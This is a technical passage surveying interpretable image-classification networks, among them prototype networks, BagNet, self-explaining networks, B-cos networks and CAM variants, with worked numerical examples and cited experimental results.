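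The convolutional layers of an ordinary CNN, with two small layers added on top, turn a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell holds a vector of 128 to 512 numbers, one per channel, which represents a patch of the photograph. A prototype is a vector of the same length. Each class has ten prototypes of its own, so a network for 200 bird species has 2,000.

For each prototype, the network calculates the squared distance $d^2$ to all 49 vectors, keeps the smallest and converts it into a similarity score:

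$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}.$$

The small number ε prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 4 gives a similarity of 0.22, a squared distance of 0.25 gives 1.61, and a perfect match gives 9.21, so the score rises steeply when two vectors nearly coincide. A linear head then computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the similarity scores.

Suppose the two-map "bird" network had a prototype layer instead of pooling. Its four cells have the vectors (4, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 2). The "bird" class has a single prototype at (3.5, 0), and the other class, "car", has one at (2, 2).

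| Prototype | Closest cell | Squared distance | Similarity | Weight for "bird" | Weight for "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bird", (3.5, 0) | Top left | 0.25 | 1.61 | 1 | −0.5 |
| "Car", (2, 2) | Bottom right | 4 | 0.22 | −0.5 | 1 |

The "bird" logit is 1.61 − 0.11 = 1.50, and the "car" logit is 0.22 − 0.80 = −0.58. Changing a similarity score changes the logits, so ProtoPNet passes the strictest test for ad-hoc methods.

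In an example from Chen and colleagues, the network correctly identifies a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head matches a stored woodpecker head with a similarity score of 6.499, and its wing matches a stored wing with a score of 4.392. A user sees each pair of matching patches side by side, with its score and weight.

### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, the head's weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. The convolutional layers and the prototypes change to minimise

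$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep},$$

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{p \,\in\, P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \|z-p\|^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{p \,\notin\, P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \|z-p\|^2,$$

where *z* runs over the patch vectors of image *i*, and $P_{y_i}$ contains the prototypes of its class. The cluster cost falls when every image has a patch close to some prototype of its own class. The separation cost falls when its patches stay far from the prototypes of other classes. For the photograph in the example, the cluster cost is 0.25 and the separation cost is −4.

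The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its class. If the example photograph belongs to the training set and no other bird patch is nearer, the "bird" prototype moves from (3.5, 0) to (4, 0). After projection, a prototype can be shown as a picture because its vector belongs to a real patch.

Moving the prototypes could change predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a short distance and the top logit is far enough ahead of the next. With *m* prototypes per class, the lead has to be at least

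$$2m \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, limits how far the prototypes may move. The logarithm never falls below log 2, so with ten prototypes per class the required lead is at least 13.9, however small the movement. The theorem therefore covers only very confident predictions, and one has to check the others by testing the network after projection.

In the third stage, only the head changes. A penalty pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero, so the network rarely identifies a bird's species by its lack of resemblance to another species. Prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several classes usually show background, and Chen and colleagues remove them automatically. The finished networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary CNNs with the same convolutional layers.

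To display a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge its 7 × 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the training photograph and draw a box around the highest-scoring 5% of pixels. This display step is post-hoc, although the method itself is ad-hoc. It assumes that each cell of the grid describes the pixels directly beneath it, but pixels from a much wider area can influence that cell.

### When close vectors do not look alike

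The main objection to ProtoPNet is that two patches can have similar vectors without looking similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* with three networks trained on CUB-200. They started with photographs in which the network had sensibly matched a bird's head with a stored head. They then searched for small pixel changes, of at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, that would move the match elsewhere. In one example, the network matched the stored head with the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity than before. The altered photographs looked the same to people, and the network still named the right species.

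This experiment requires someone to tamper with the photograph, but another by Hoffmann and colleagues is closer to everyday conditions. They chose half of the species at random and strongly compressed their images as JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. The networks learned to use these traces. When they were tested on uncompressed photographs of the same species, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The explanations had shown matching bird parts, and nothing in them indicated that compression mattered. The same could happen in a hospital if most images of one disease came from one scanner.

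Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They found that training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

Even a reasonable match can be ambiguous. If a patch with a pelican's beak matches a stored pelican beak, the network may be responding to the orange colour, the shape or the white neck beside it. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, measure this by changing one property of the photograph at a time: hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture. The importance of a property is

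$$\phi = g - \hat g,$$

where *g* is the similarity to the prototype before the change and $\hat g$ the similarity afterwards at the same position. To describe a prototype in general, they average this difference over the training images and give more weight to images that resemble the prototype. Otherwise, the many photographs without a pelican beak would make every property look unimportant.

The network matched one green patch from a spotted catbird by its dotted texture rather than its hue, so it also gave a high score to a patch of a different colour from another species. A user who saw only the two patches would probably have looked for something green. The method requires changing one property without affecting the others, which is difficult. Smoothing away texture, for example, may also blur small shapes.

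### Trees and shared prototypes

Two thousand prototypes are too many for a person to inspect before trusting a network. ProtoTree, from *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), arranges prototypes in a decision tree and needs about a tenth as many as ProtoPNet. At each branching point, the network checks whether one prototype appears in the photograph. The user can follow a path such as "no red head, striped wing, long beak" to the species. The tree was more accurate than ProtoPNet on photographs of birds and cars.

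A short path helps only if its steps make sense. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reproduce an example in which ProtoTree gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to patches that people may not find alike. After surveying 53 papers, they conclude that the number and quality of prototypes remain the main problem. A small set of prototypes is easier to read, but a larger one can represent more meaningful parts.

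PIP-Net, which Nauta and others introduced in 2023, changes how prototypes arise. It has no stored vectors to compare with. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes the steps. The convolutional layers produce a grid with one channel per prototype, and a softmax across the channels makes the values at each position add up to 1. The prototypes thus compete for each patch, and ideally one wins outright. The network keeps each prototype's highest value anywhere in the image, $s_k$, and adds these up for each class. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) gives the sum as

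$$\ell_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, s_k, \qquad w_{c,k} \ge 0.$$

Because no weight is negative, a prototype can only add to a class's score. If the photograph contains no prototype that matters to any class, all the scores stay near zero, and the network can leave the photograph unclassified.

PIP-Net also addresses the objection about similarity during training. The total loss, as *Birds look like cars* (2025) writes it, is

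$$L = \lambda_C L_C + \lambda_A L_A + \lambda_U L_U,$$

where $L_C$ measures errors on the class labels. The alignment loss $L_A$ compares two altered versions of the same image, for example with different colours, and rewards the network for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype. On its own, this loss has a trivial solution in which every patch goes to one prototype. $L_U$ prevents that by requiring every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of images.

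The alignment loss trains the network to ignore the alterations its designers thought of, but it cannot guarantee that all the things a prototype matches share a meaning. *Personalized Interpretability* reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes that lack conceptual clarity.

### How the prototypes hold up

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, trained three designs with the same ResNet-50 layers and compared them on 22 measures. ProtoPool, the third design, lets classes share prototypes from a common pool. The table shows results on CUB-200. A prototype counts as active for an image if its similarity score exceeds a tenth of the highest score for that image.

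| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active prototypes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPNet without background prototypes | 69.1% | 1,892 | 1,262 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

An explanation that shows a user the top few matches thus leaves out more than a thousand other active prototypes in ProtoPNet. This count somewhat overstates the problem because it ignores the head's weights. About 99.3% of those weights are practically zero, which leaves an average of 14 prototypes per species. To see why the network classified a bird as one sparrow species rather than another, a user would have to compare two sums of about 14 terms each. Ruling out all the other species would take far more work.

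Schlinge and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell after pruning because the background prototypes had contributed to the predictions. The drop of about one percentage point is weak evidence for this, since it is smaller than the variation between their training runs. ProtoPNet's head also had one negative weight for every four positive ones, although training is supposed to discourage negative weights. This is a stronger sign that the decision is complicated.

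PIP-Net did best overall. Its prototypes marked clearly different places and changed least when Schlinge and colleagues altered the photographs, for instance by adding noise and JPEG compression. However, they compressed the photographs much less than Hoffmann and colleagues did, using a quality setting of 90% rather than 20%. PIP-Net's prototypes also covered more background than ProtoPNet's. Schlinge and colleagues acknowledge that their training differed from the original procedures, and they expected lower accuracy as a result. They also gave PIP-Net a 7 × 7 grid instead of the 28 × 28 grid its designers used.

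These measures cannot show whether a prototype means anything to an expert. In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) trained ProtoPNet to distinguish benign from malignant breast masses in mammograms and asked a radiologist with 16 years of experience to rate the results. The radiologist found only 50% of the benign prototypes acceptable, compared with about 88% of the malignant ones. She also examined the strongest match in each of 30 test images and judged 20 clinically similar.

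The other ten matches are perhaps the most informative result, because the images were unaltered and the network's matches still differed from the radiologist's judgement of similarity a third of the time. Carloni suggests that malignant masses have conspicuous features, such as spiky edges, whereas judging a mass benign usually requires two views of the breast. The percentages are rough because they come from only one radiologist and one small set of images. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) compared three prototype networks on the same collection of mammograms and also concluded that they need fewer irrelevant prototypes. The relevant ones often mixed several kinds of abnormality.

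### Prototypes that collapse together

The ten prototypes of a class are meant to represent different parts of a bird, but they often end up representing the same one. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows a ProtoPNet explanation in which three of the four strongest prototypes mark overlapping regions near the wing. The explanation appears to offer several independent reasons when it repeats one. The cluster loss does not prevent this, because it is satisfied when a single patch lies close to a single prototype.

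Zhu and colleagues compute the prototypes by clustering instead of adjusting them through the loss. They take the patch vectors from all images of a class, discard the background, divide the rest into groups of about equal size, and use each group's average as a prototype. Every part of a bird therefore belongs to some prototype, but requiring groups of equal size is arbitrary because a wing usually covers more patches than a beak.

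*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to neural collapse, the tendency of features from one class to converge to their mean late in training. If all the patch vectors of a species became identical, its prototypes would have to coincide. But the original finding concerns one vector per image, usually after pooling. In the two-map network, every bird photograph could have the pooled values (1, 0.5) while its beak cell still differed from its branch cell. Neural collapse may therefore contribute to the problem, but it does not force the prototypes to converge.

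Their remedy works whatever the cause. They require the prototype directions $u_{c,k}$ of a class to have length 1 and to be perpendicular to one another, so no two can be the same. The logit is

$$z_c = \sum_k \sigma_{c,k} \max_{h,w}\,\big(u_{c,k}^\top F_{h,w}\big)^2,$$

where $F_{h,w}$ is the patch vector at one position and $\sigma_{c,k}$ a non-negative weight that training can reduce to zero. Perpendicular directions can still respond to the same body part, so two further penalties make each direction's map compact and discourage overlap between maps.

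Jia and colleagues tested the network on birds with and without the perpendicularity requirement. Without it, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 85.2%, and consistency, a measure of how reliably a prototype marks the same body part in different photographs, fell from 76.8 to 65.0. However, the directions are no longer vectors of real patches. To show a direction to a user, the method looks up the training patch that responds to it most strongly, so it loses the exact link between prototype and picture that ProtoPNet obtains by projection.

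### Editing the prototypes

Readable prototypes make faults easy to spot, but correcting them usually means retraining the network. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid this by computing a whole set of heads that work almost equally well. They leave the convolutional layers and prototypes unchanged. If $w^*$ is the best set of head weights, ℓ the training loss and θ the highest loss they will accept, then the acceptable weights *w* approximately satisfy

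$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*) \le \theta - \ell(w^*),$$

where *H* describes how the loss curves around $w^*$. When a user rejects a prototype, the program sets its weight to zero and looks for an acceptable combination of the remaining weights.

Suppose two overlapping prototypes both have a weight of 1, *H* has 2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and the loss may rise by at most 0.8. Setting only the first weight to zero raises the loss by 1, which exceeds the limit. If the second weight is also raised to 1.5, the loss rises by only 0.75. The program can therefore remove the first prototype, and each such correction takes seconds.

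Donnelly and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies skin lesions with 21 prototypes. Ten of these missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of the ten raised test accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program reported that it could not remove the tenth without too great a loss. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

They present this warning as protection against a bad edit, and it is if the goal is accuracy on similar images. But the warning also shows that the network depends on something other than the lesion. If that clue is an accident of how the images were collected, the user may be right to insist on the edit. The test images probably contain the same accident, so they will not reveal the problem. Removing a prototype also leaves the convolutional layers unchanged, so other prototypes may still carry the unwanted information.

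### BagNet: adding up evidence from small patches

Other designs do without stored examples. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified ResNet-50 so that each cell of its last feature maps depends only on a small square of pixels. In the resulting network, BagNet, each square gives evidence for or against every class, and the logit is the average:

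$$S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} e_c(p),$$

where $e_c(p)$ is the evidence that patch *p* provides for class *c*. Class activation mapping does the same calculation for an ordinary ResNet-50, but there a cell's score may come from pixels almost anywhere in the photograph. In BagNet, the responsible pixels must lie within the patch, so the heatmap gives their location reliably.

BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet using patches of 33 × 33 pixels, each about 2% of a standard input image. It matched AlexNet with patches of only 17 × 17 pixels.

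BagNet averages its patch scores, so the positions of the patches don't affect the result. If one could rearrange them without creating new edges, a bird with its head below its feet would get the same score as a normal one. Brendel and Bethge take BagNet's accuracy as a sign that ordinary CNNs may also rely mostly on local details, and may outperform older methods because of better tuning rather than a different strategy. This is plausible, but BagNet's accuracy shows only that local details are enough to classify many ImageNet photographs, and another network may classify them in a different way.

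BagNet is unsuitable when the relation between distant parts matters, for example when a diagnosis depends on comparing the two lungs. It also doesn't explain why a patch counts as evidence, because a deep network still processes each patch. A person may be unable to see why a few feathers favour one species over another.

### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a more general kind of readable sum in 2018. A self-explaining neural network computes a score

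$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x),$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the amount of concept *i* in the input and $\theta_i(x)$ its weight. Unlike the weights of an ordinary linear head, these weights depend on the input, because another network computes them. "Red chest" can thus count for a lot in one photograph and very little in another.

This form alone guarantees almost no interpretability, because almost any function can be written in it, however unreadable the function is. For example, if the only concept is the input itself, the function $x^2$ fits the form with a weight of θ(*x*) = *x*. At *x* = 3, the weight is 3, so a user would expect an increase of 0.1 in the input to raise the output by 0.3. The output actually rises by about 0.6, because the slope there is 6.

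The designers therefore add a penalty on the difference between the network's true gradient and the gradient it would have if the weights stayed constant:

$$\Big\|\nabla_x f(x) - \sum_i \theta_i(x)\,\nabla_x h_i(x)\Big\|.$$

In the example, the difference is 6 − 3 = 3. If the penalty is close to zero, the weights also predict what a small change in the input would do. As with any penalty, training reduces the difference but does not eliminate it.

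The concepts have no labels. Training encourages them to be sparse and to retain enough information to reconstruct the input, and people then interpret each one from the images where it is strongest. People may misname the terms even if the sum is exact, as can happen with any unit interpreted from its top images.

### B-cos networks

B-cos networks carry the idea of a readable sum down to the pixels. An ordinary unit's weighted sum can be large even for an input that only partly resembles the weights. Böhle (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaces this operation throughout the network. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) gives the new one as

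$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = \hat w^\top x \cdot |\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1},$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input points in the same direction. If B is 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum.

The inputs (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5. If B = 2 and *w* = (1, 0), the weighted sum for (3, 4) is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The input (5, 0) is aligned with the weights, so its cosine is 1 and the output is 5. An ordinary unit would output 3 and 5. With B = 3, the output for (3, 4) would fall to 1.08, while the output for (5, 0) would still be 5.

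The output cannot exceed the length of the input, and it reaches that limit only when the input and the weights are aligned. To produce a high logit for the correct class, training must therefore align the weights with patterns that occur in images of that class.

The operation also has a useful algebraic property. One can attach the cosine factor to the weights instead of the sum:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = \tilde w(x)^\top x, \qquad \tilde w(x) = |\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w.$$

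For the input (3, 4), the adjusted weights are (0.6, 0), and 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4 is again 1.8. Once the input is given, the unit is just a weighted sum with no added constant. A whole layer is then a matrix, and a stack of layers is a product of matrices, which is itself a matrix:

$$f(x) = W_L(a_{L-1}) \cdots W_2(a_1)\,W_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x,$$

where $a_1$ to $a_{L-1}$ are the outputs of the successive layers. The network therefore equals a single linear map, but a different one for each input.

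Two layers are enough to check this. The first layer has units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), which output 1.8 and 3.2 for the input (3, 4). The second layer has one unit with weights (0.6, 0.8), which outputs about 3.61. Multiplying the adjusted weights of both layers gives a weight of 0.357 for the first input and 0.635 for the second. The inputs therefore contribute 1.07 and 2.54, which add up to the network's output of 3.61.

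For a photograph, the row of *W*(*x*) that belongs to "bird" contains one weight for each pixel value. Multiplying each weight by its pixel value gives a map that sums exactly to the logit. A ReLU network without added constants can be rewritten in the same way, but *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out that its weights generally do not align with the input, so the map is correct but looks like noise. In B-cos networks, the weights resemble the relevant parts of the image. Böhle built the operation into VGG, ResNet, Inception and DenseNet networks, with similar performance on ImageNet.

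An exact sum can still mislead someone who wants to know how changing the image would affect the output. For the single unit with weights (1, 0) and input vector (3, 4), the second input contributes 0. Yet setting that input to 0 would raise the output from 1.8 to 3, because the input vector would then align perfectly with the weights. The second input affects the output only through the cosine, which the linear map treats as fixed. A B-cos map faithfully shows how the logit divides among the pixels, but it doesn't show how the pixels jointly determine the linear map's weights.

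### The feature extractor underneath

All of these networks make part of the computation readable and leave another part unexplained.

| Design | What a person can read | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and PIP-Net | Which prototypes matched and how they affected the decision | Why the convolutional layers treat two patches as alike |
| BagNet | How much each patch counted for each class | Why a patch counts as evidence |
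| Self-explaining network | The amount and weight of each concept | What the concepts mean and how the network computes their amounts and weights |
| B-cos network | How much each pixel contributed | Why this image led to these weights |

In prototype networks, the unexplained convolutional layers are far larger than the readable part. With 2,000 prototypes of 128 numbers each and 200 classes, ProtoPNet has 256,000 numbers in its prototypes and 400,000 in its head. The convolutional layers have about 11 million weights even in a small backbone such as ResNet-18. If these layers give a beak and a compression artifact similar vectors, an explanation that accurately reflects the network's computation will still show the artifact as a match with a beak.

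Limiting the extractor's receptive field removes some of the uncertainty about which pixels contributed to the evidence. In BagNet, a patch's evidence depends only on the pixels inside that patch. ProtoPNet's extractor has a larger receptive field, so when it draws a box around a beak, the match may depend on a branch well outside the box. One can test this as in an ordinary CNN, by covering the branch and recomputing the similarity score.

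## Methods that fall on both sides of the division

BagNet computes a logit by averaging the scores of its patches, and class activation mapping (CAM) divides the logit of an ordinary ResNet-50 among positions in the same way. Yet researchers call BagNet ad-hoc and CAM post-hoc. Such cases test the three criteria for the division: when someone applies the method, whether it changes the network's predictions, and whether the network computes its prediction through the explanation.

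### Pooling and the head can change places

An ordinary CNN pools each feature map and then applies the head's weights, whereas CAM applies the weights at every cell and leaves the averaging until last. Both orders give the same logit:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_p A^k_p\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_p\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p M_c(p),$$

where *N* is the number of cells in a map, $A^k_p$ is the value of map *k* at cell *p* and $M_c$ is the CAM map. The middle step only adds up the same products in a different order. If the head also has a constant for the class, one can add it to every cell of the map, which raises the mean by that constant.

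The two-map "bird" network gives 1.5 both as the weighted sum of the maps' averages, 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5, and as the mean of the CAM's cells, (8 + 0 + 0 − 2) / 4.

The swap works because averaging and the head are both linear. It fails with max pooling, where pooling first would give 2 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 6, but the largest cell of the weighted map is 8. It also fails for VGG-16 because the head has ReLUs between its dense layers.

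CAM is post-hoc in its timing and leaves every prediction unchanged. The remaining criterion is harder to apply because the map accounts for the whole logit, but an ordinary ResNet-50 never computes the map.

### The same map, built in

Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *TTE-CAM*, make a trained network compute class activation maps as part of its prediction, without retraining. They replace the head with a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same weighted sum at every cell of the feature map, and copy the trained weights into it. The network then averages the resulting maps to get the logits. They converted two ResNet-50s, one trained to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and the other to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Both kept their accuracy, because taking the weighted sum before averaging gives the same logits as taking it afterward.

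Djoumessi and Berens write that the new maps "are identical to CAM". Yet they call the converted network self-explainable and post-hoc methods inherently unfaithful, because the maps from such methods do not directly drive the output. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the two networks give the same output for every image and their maps divide that output in the same way. If one map represents this division faithfully, the other does too.

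The conversion puts the map on the path from the image to the logit, so overwriting the map changes the logit. Setting the top left cell of the "bird" map from 8 to 0 lowers the logit from 1.5 to −0.5. A hospital that uses the network gets the maps for all classes in the same pass as the prediction, without separate explanation software that might read the wrong layer. An auditor can check that the map on the doctor's screen is the one the network averaged. The head has to compute its weighted sums at all 49 cells of a 7 × 7 grid instead of once, but this is still a small part of the network's computation.

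TTE-CAM's maps are no better than CAM's and are just as coarse. When Djoumessi and Berens masked the ten highest-scoring regions, the relative drop in the predicted probability was the same for both methods, at 0.629 on the retinal photographs and 0.953 on the X-rays. TTE-CAM also cannot convert networks such as VGG-16.

Any criterion that separates CAM from TTE-CAM must therefore depend on how a network is wired, not on what it computes. The implementation invariance axiom rules out this kind of dependence for saliency methods.

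### Training with the map in place

Djoumessi and Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, use the same kind of head but train the network with it. For ResNet-50, this alone makes no mathematical difference. The logits depend on the weights in the same way as before, so training also adjusts the weights in the same way, and any difference in the result comes from chance. What can make a difference is an optional penalty on the maps:

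$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{p,c} |M_c(p)| + \lambda_2 \sum_{p,c} M_c(p)^2.$$

The absolute values in the "bird" map of 8, 0, 0 and −2 add up to 10. A map of 6, 0, 0 and 0 gives the same logit with a total of 6, so the $\lambda_1$ term discourages evidence that cancels out. The $\lambda_2$ term favours spreading the evidence, because four cells of 1.5 give the same logit of 1.5 as a single cell of 6, but their squares add up to 9 instead of 36.

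With only the $\lambda_1$ term, the highlighted regions were typically a subset of those highlighted without a penalty. On the medical images, this version of ResNet-50 matched clinicians' lesion markings more closely than the post-hoc methods did. The exception was guided backpropagation, which matched them more closely on retinal photographs when Djoumessi and Berens counted only the top three regions. The penalised network is ad-hoc by all three criteria, although its head has the same form as TTE-CAM's.

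### Every such CNN is already a prototype network

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, build on the pooling identity. They define a self-explainable model as one that compares feature vectors with prototypes and turns the similarities into class scores by a simple operation. They prove that any CNN with average pooling and a linear head meets this definition. Each class's prototype is its list of head weights, the similarity is the weighted sum at one cell, and the simple operation is averaging.

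In the two-map network, the "bird" prototype is (2, −1). The four cells have the vectors (4, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 2), so their similarities to the prototype are 8, 0, 0 and −2, the same values as in the CAM map.

The example also shows why such prototypes are poor. ReLU leaves no negative values in the feature maps, so no photograph can have the features (2, −1), and there is no typical bird to show the user. The similarity does not peak at the prototype either, since (4, −2) would score twice as high as (2, −1). The weights describe only which side of a boundary birds lie on, so they do not locate a typical bird in the feature space.

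Boubekki and Clemmensen measured this with the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The pooled features of the "bird" photograph, (1, 0.5), have a cosine of 0.6 with the prototype. In a trained ResNet-34, the average cosine between a class's weights and its own images was 0.48 on handwritten digits, 0.46 on a set of everyday photographs and 0.51 on CUB-200. The table compares three kinds of prototype on CUB-200.

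| Prototypes | Average cosine with own class | Average cosine with other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Head weights of an ordinary CNN | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Class averages (KMEx) | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.98 | 0.97 |

ProtoPNet's prototypes have a high cosine with the right class, but they are almost as closely aligned with the wrong classes, so the high cosine alone does not show that a prototype is specific to its class. The head weights separate the classes well but do not represent any of them.

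The theorem is correct, but it depends on a definition of "self-explainable" that does not require anyone to recognise the prototypes. The criterion that the prediction must be computed through the explanation has the same gap, because it concerns faithfulness, and people may be unable to understand a faithful explanation.

### Replacing the head with typical examples

*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) introduced KMEx, the method that produces the class averages in the table. KMEx keeps the convolutional layers of a trained network and discards its head. K-means clustering then divides the pooled features of each class's training images into a few groups, and the average of each group becomes a prototype. A new image gets the class of the nearest prototype, and the user sees the training image closest to that prototype.

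KMEx changes some predictions, although overall accuracy stays close to the original. Suppose the "bird" prototype is at (1, 0.5) and the other class's prototype is at (0, 0). For a photograph with pooled values of (0.4, 0.1), the original two-map network produces a logit of 0.7 for "bird" and 0 for the other class, so it predicts "bird". The photograph's squared distance is 0.52 from the "bird" prototype and 0.17 from the other, so KMEx predicts the other class.

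Gautam and colleagues say that the conversion is "not a post-hoc explainability method per se", because it produces another model with its own way of reaching predictions. Boubekki and Clemmensen call the same procedure post-hoc, although Boubekki worked on both papers. Each description suits a different use. If a hospital acts on KMEx's predictions, the prototypes explain them exactly. If it keeps the original network and shows the prototypes beside the network's answers, KMEx is a proxy model and, like any proxy, may reach the same answer in a different way.

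This risk is smaller for KMEx than for a proxy that copies only outputs, because KMEx shares the network's convolutional layers. Gautam and colleagues compared saliency maps from the original ResNet-34 with those from the converted network, using a measure that is 0 for identical maps. Across seven datasets, the difference was between 0.09 and 0.72 for KMEx, and between 0.75 and 4.79 for ProtoPNets they trained separately.

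### Turning a trained network into a B-cos network

B-cos networks shrink a unit's output when its input does not align with its weights, which makes their pixel maps readable. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) convert trained conventional networks into B-cos networks instead of training B-cos networks from scratch. They found that several apparent differences between the two kinds of network can be removed without changing what the network computes.

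| Property | Ordinary network | Converted network | Does the output change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour channels | 3 | 6 | No |
| Activation function | ReLU | ReLU | No |
| Length of the weight vectors | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | No |
| Constants in the layers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exponent B | 1 | 2 | Yes |

B-cos networks receive each colour twice, as its value and as 1 minus that value, so that their explanations can appear in colour. After the usual normalisation, the extra channels are the negatives of the first three. Arya and colleagues therefore assign half of each weight to the original channel and the negative of that half to its partner. A weight of 0.8 on a red value of 0.5 contributes 0.4, and the two weights that replace it contribute 0.4 × 0.5 + (−0.4) × (−0.5), which is also 0.4.

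The original B-cos networks scale every weight vector to length 1. Arya and colleagues skip this step because batch normalisation usually follows and cancels any change of scale. Setting B to its lowest value, 1, removes the cosine factor, so an ordinary network is already a B-cos network with B = 1 and added bias terms.

Removing the constants and raising B to 2 do alter the output, so the network needs further training on its original task. Arya and colleagues tried introducing the changes gradually, but making them all at once worked about as well. They measured localisation with the grid pointing game, using grids of nine photographs. These are the results for ResNet-18:

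| Network | Localisation |
|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% |
| Converted, constants kept | 47.2% |
| Converted, constants removed | 87.6% |
| B-cos network trained from scratch | 87.4% |

Removing the constants while leaving B at 1 gave only 33.8%, so ResNet-18 needed both changes. In single runs with a ResNet-50, localisation was 92.6% with constants and 92.7% without, so ResNet-18's large gain from removing them is not typical. Removing them is still useful because the pixel map leaves out whatever they contribute.

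The order of pooling and the head also matters here, unlike in TTE-CAM, because a B-cos head with B = 2 is not linear. For the four cells of the two-map network, applying a head with weights (1, 0) before pooling gives 4, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1. Pooling first gives (1, 0.5), for which the head outputs about 0.89. When Arya and colleagues put pooling first in ResNet-18, accuracy stayed at 71.5% but localisation fell from 86.8% to 63.8%.

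The conversion took up to 90 further passes through ImageNet. ResNet-18 needed 29 to match the accuracy of a B-cos network trained from scratch for 90, so conversion was about three times as fast. A ResNet-50 with stronger starting weights needed only ten, which made conversion nine times as fast. The average speed-up was 5.2 times across the ten networks, including transformers, that reached the target accuracy. This average excludes two networks that never reached it. These figures don't count the original training time, which is fair for anyone who downloads a network that is already trained.

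B-cosification is post-hoc in timing, since it starts from a trained network. But it changes the network's predictions, and the converted network computes its logits through the same linear map that it displays as an explanation. Arya and colleagues call the converted network inherently interpretable.

### Concept bottlenecks for finished networks

Concept bottleneck models are a standard ad-hoc design, but Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, build them from finished networks. They keep the convolutional layers fixed and learn a vector $v_i$ for each concept, as TCAV does, from 50 pairs of images with and without it. These images can come from a different dataset. If there are none, CLIP can turn a written description into a vector. The value of concept *i* for an image with pooled features *a* is

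$$c_i = \frac{a \cdot v_i}{\|v_i\|^2},$$

and a new linear head with few nonzero weights computes the logits from these values.

Koh and colleagues point out that finding a direction that predicts a concept well is not enough to know how to change the network's activations for that concept alone. In the converted network, a user can overwrite the concept's value or delete its weight, and deleting the weight affects every later prediction.

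The available concepts may not be enough for the task, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a hybrid version that adds a second linear head, *r*, which reads the features directly:

$$S = g(c) + r(a).$$

Suppose the concepts give "bird" a logit of 1.2 and the residual *r* adds 0.3. The concepts then explain 1.2 of the total 1.5, and correcting them cannot change the remaining 0.3. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the residual raised accuracy from 52% to 68%, which means many correct answers depended on it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual mostly corrected wrong predictions, but they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the drawback as reduced faithfulness to the bottleneck.

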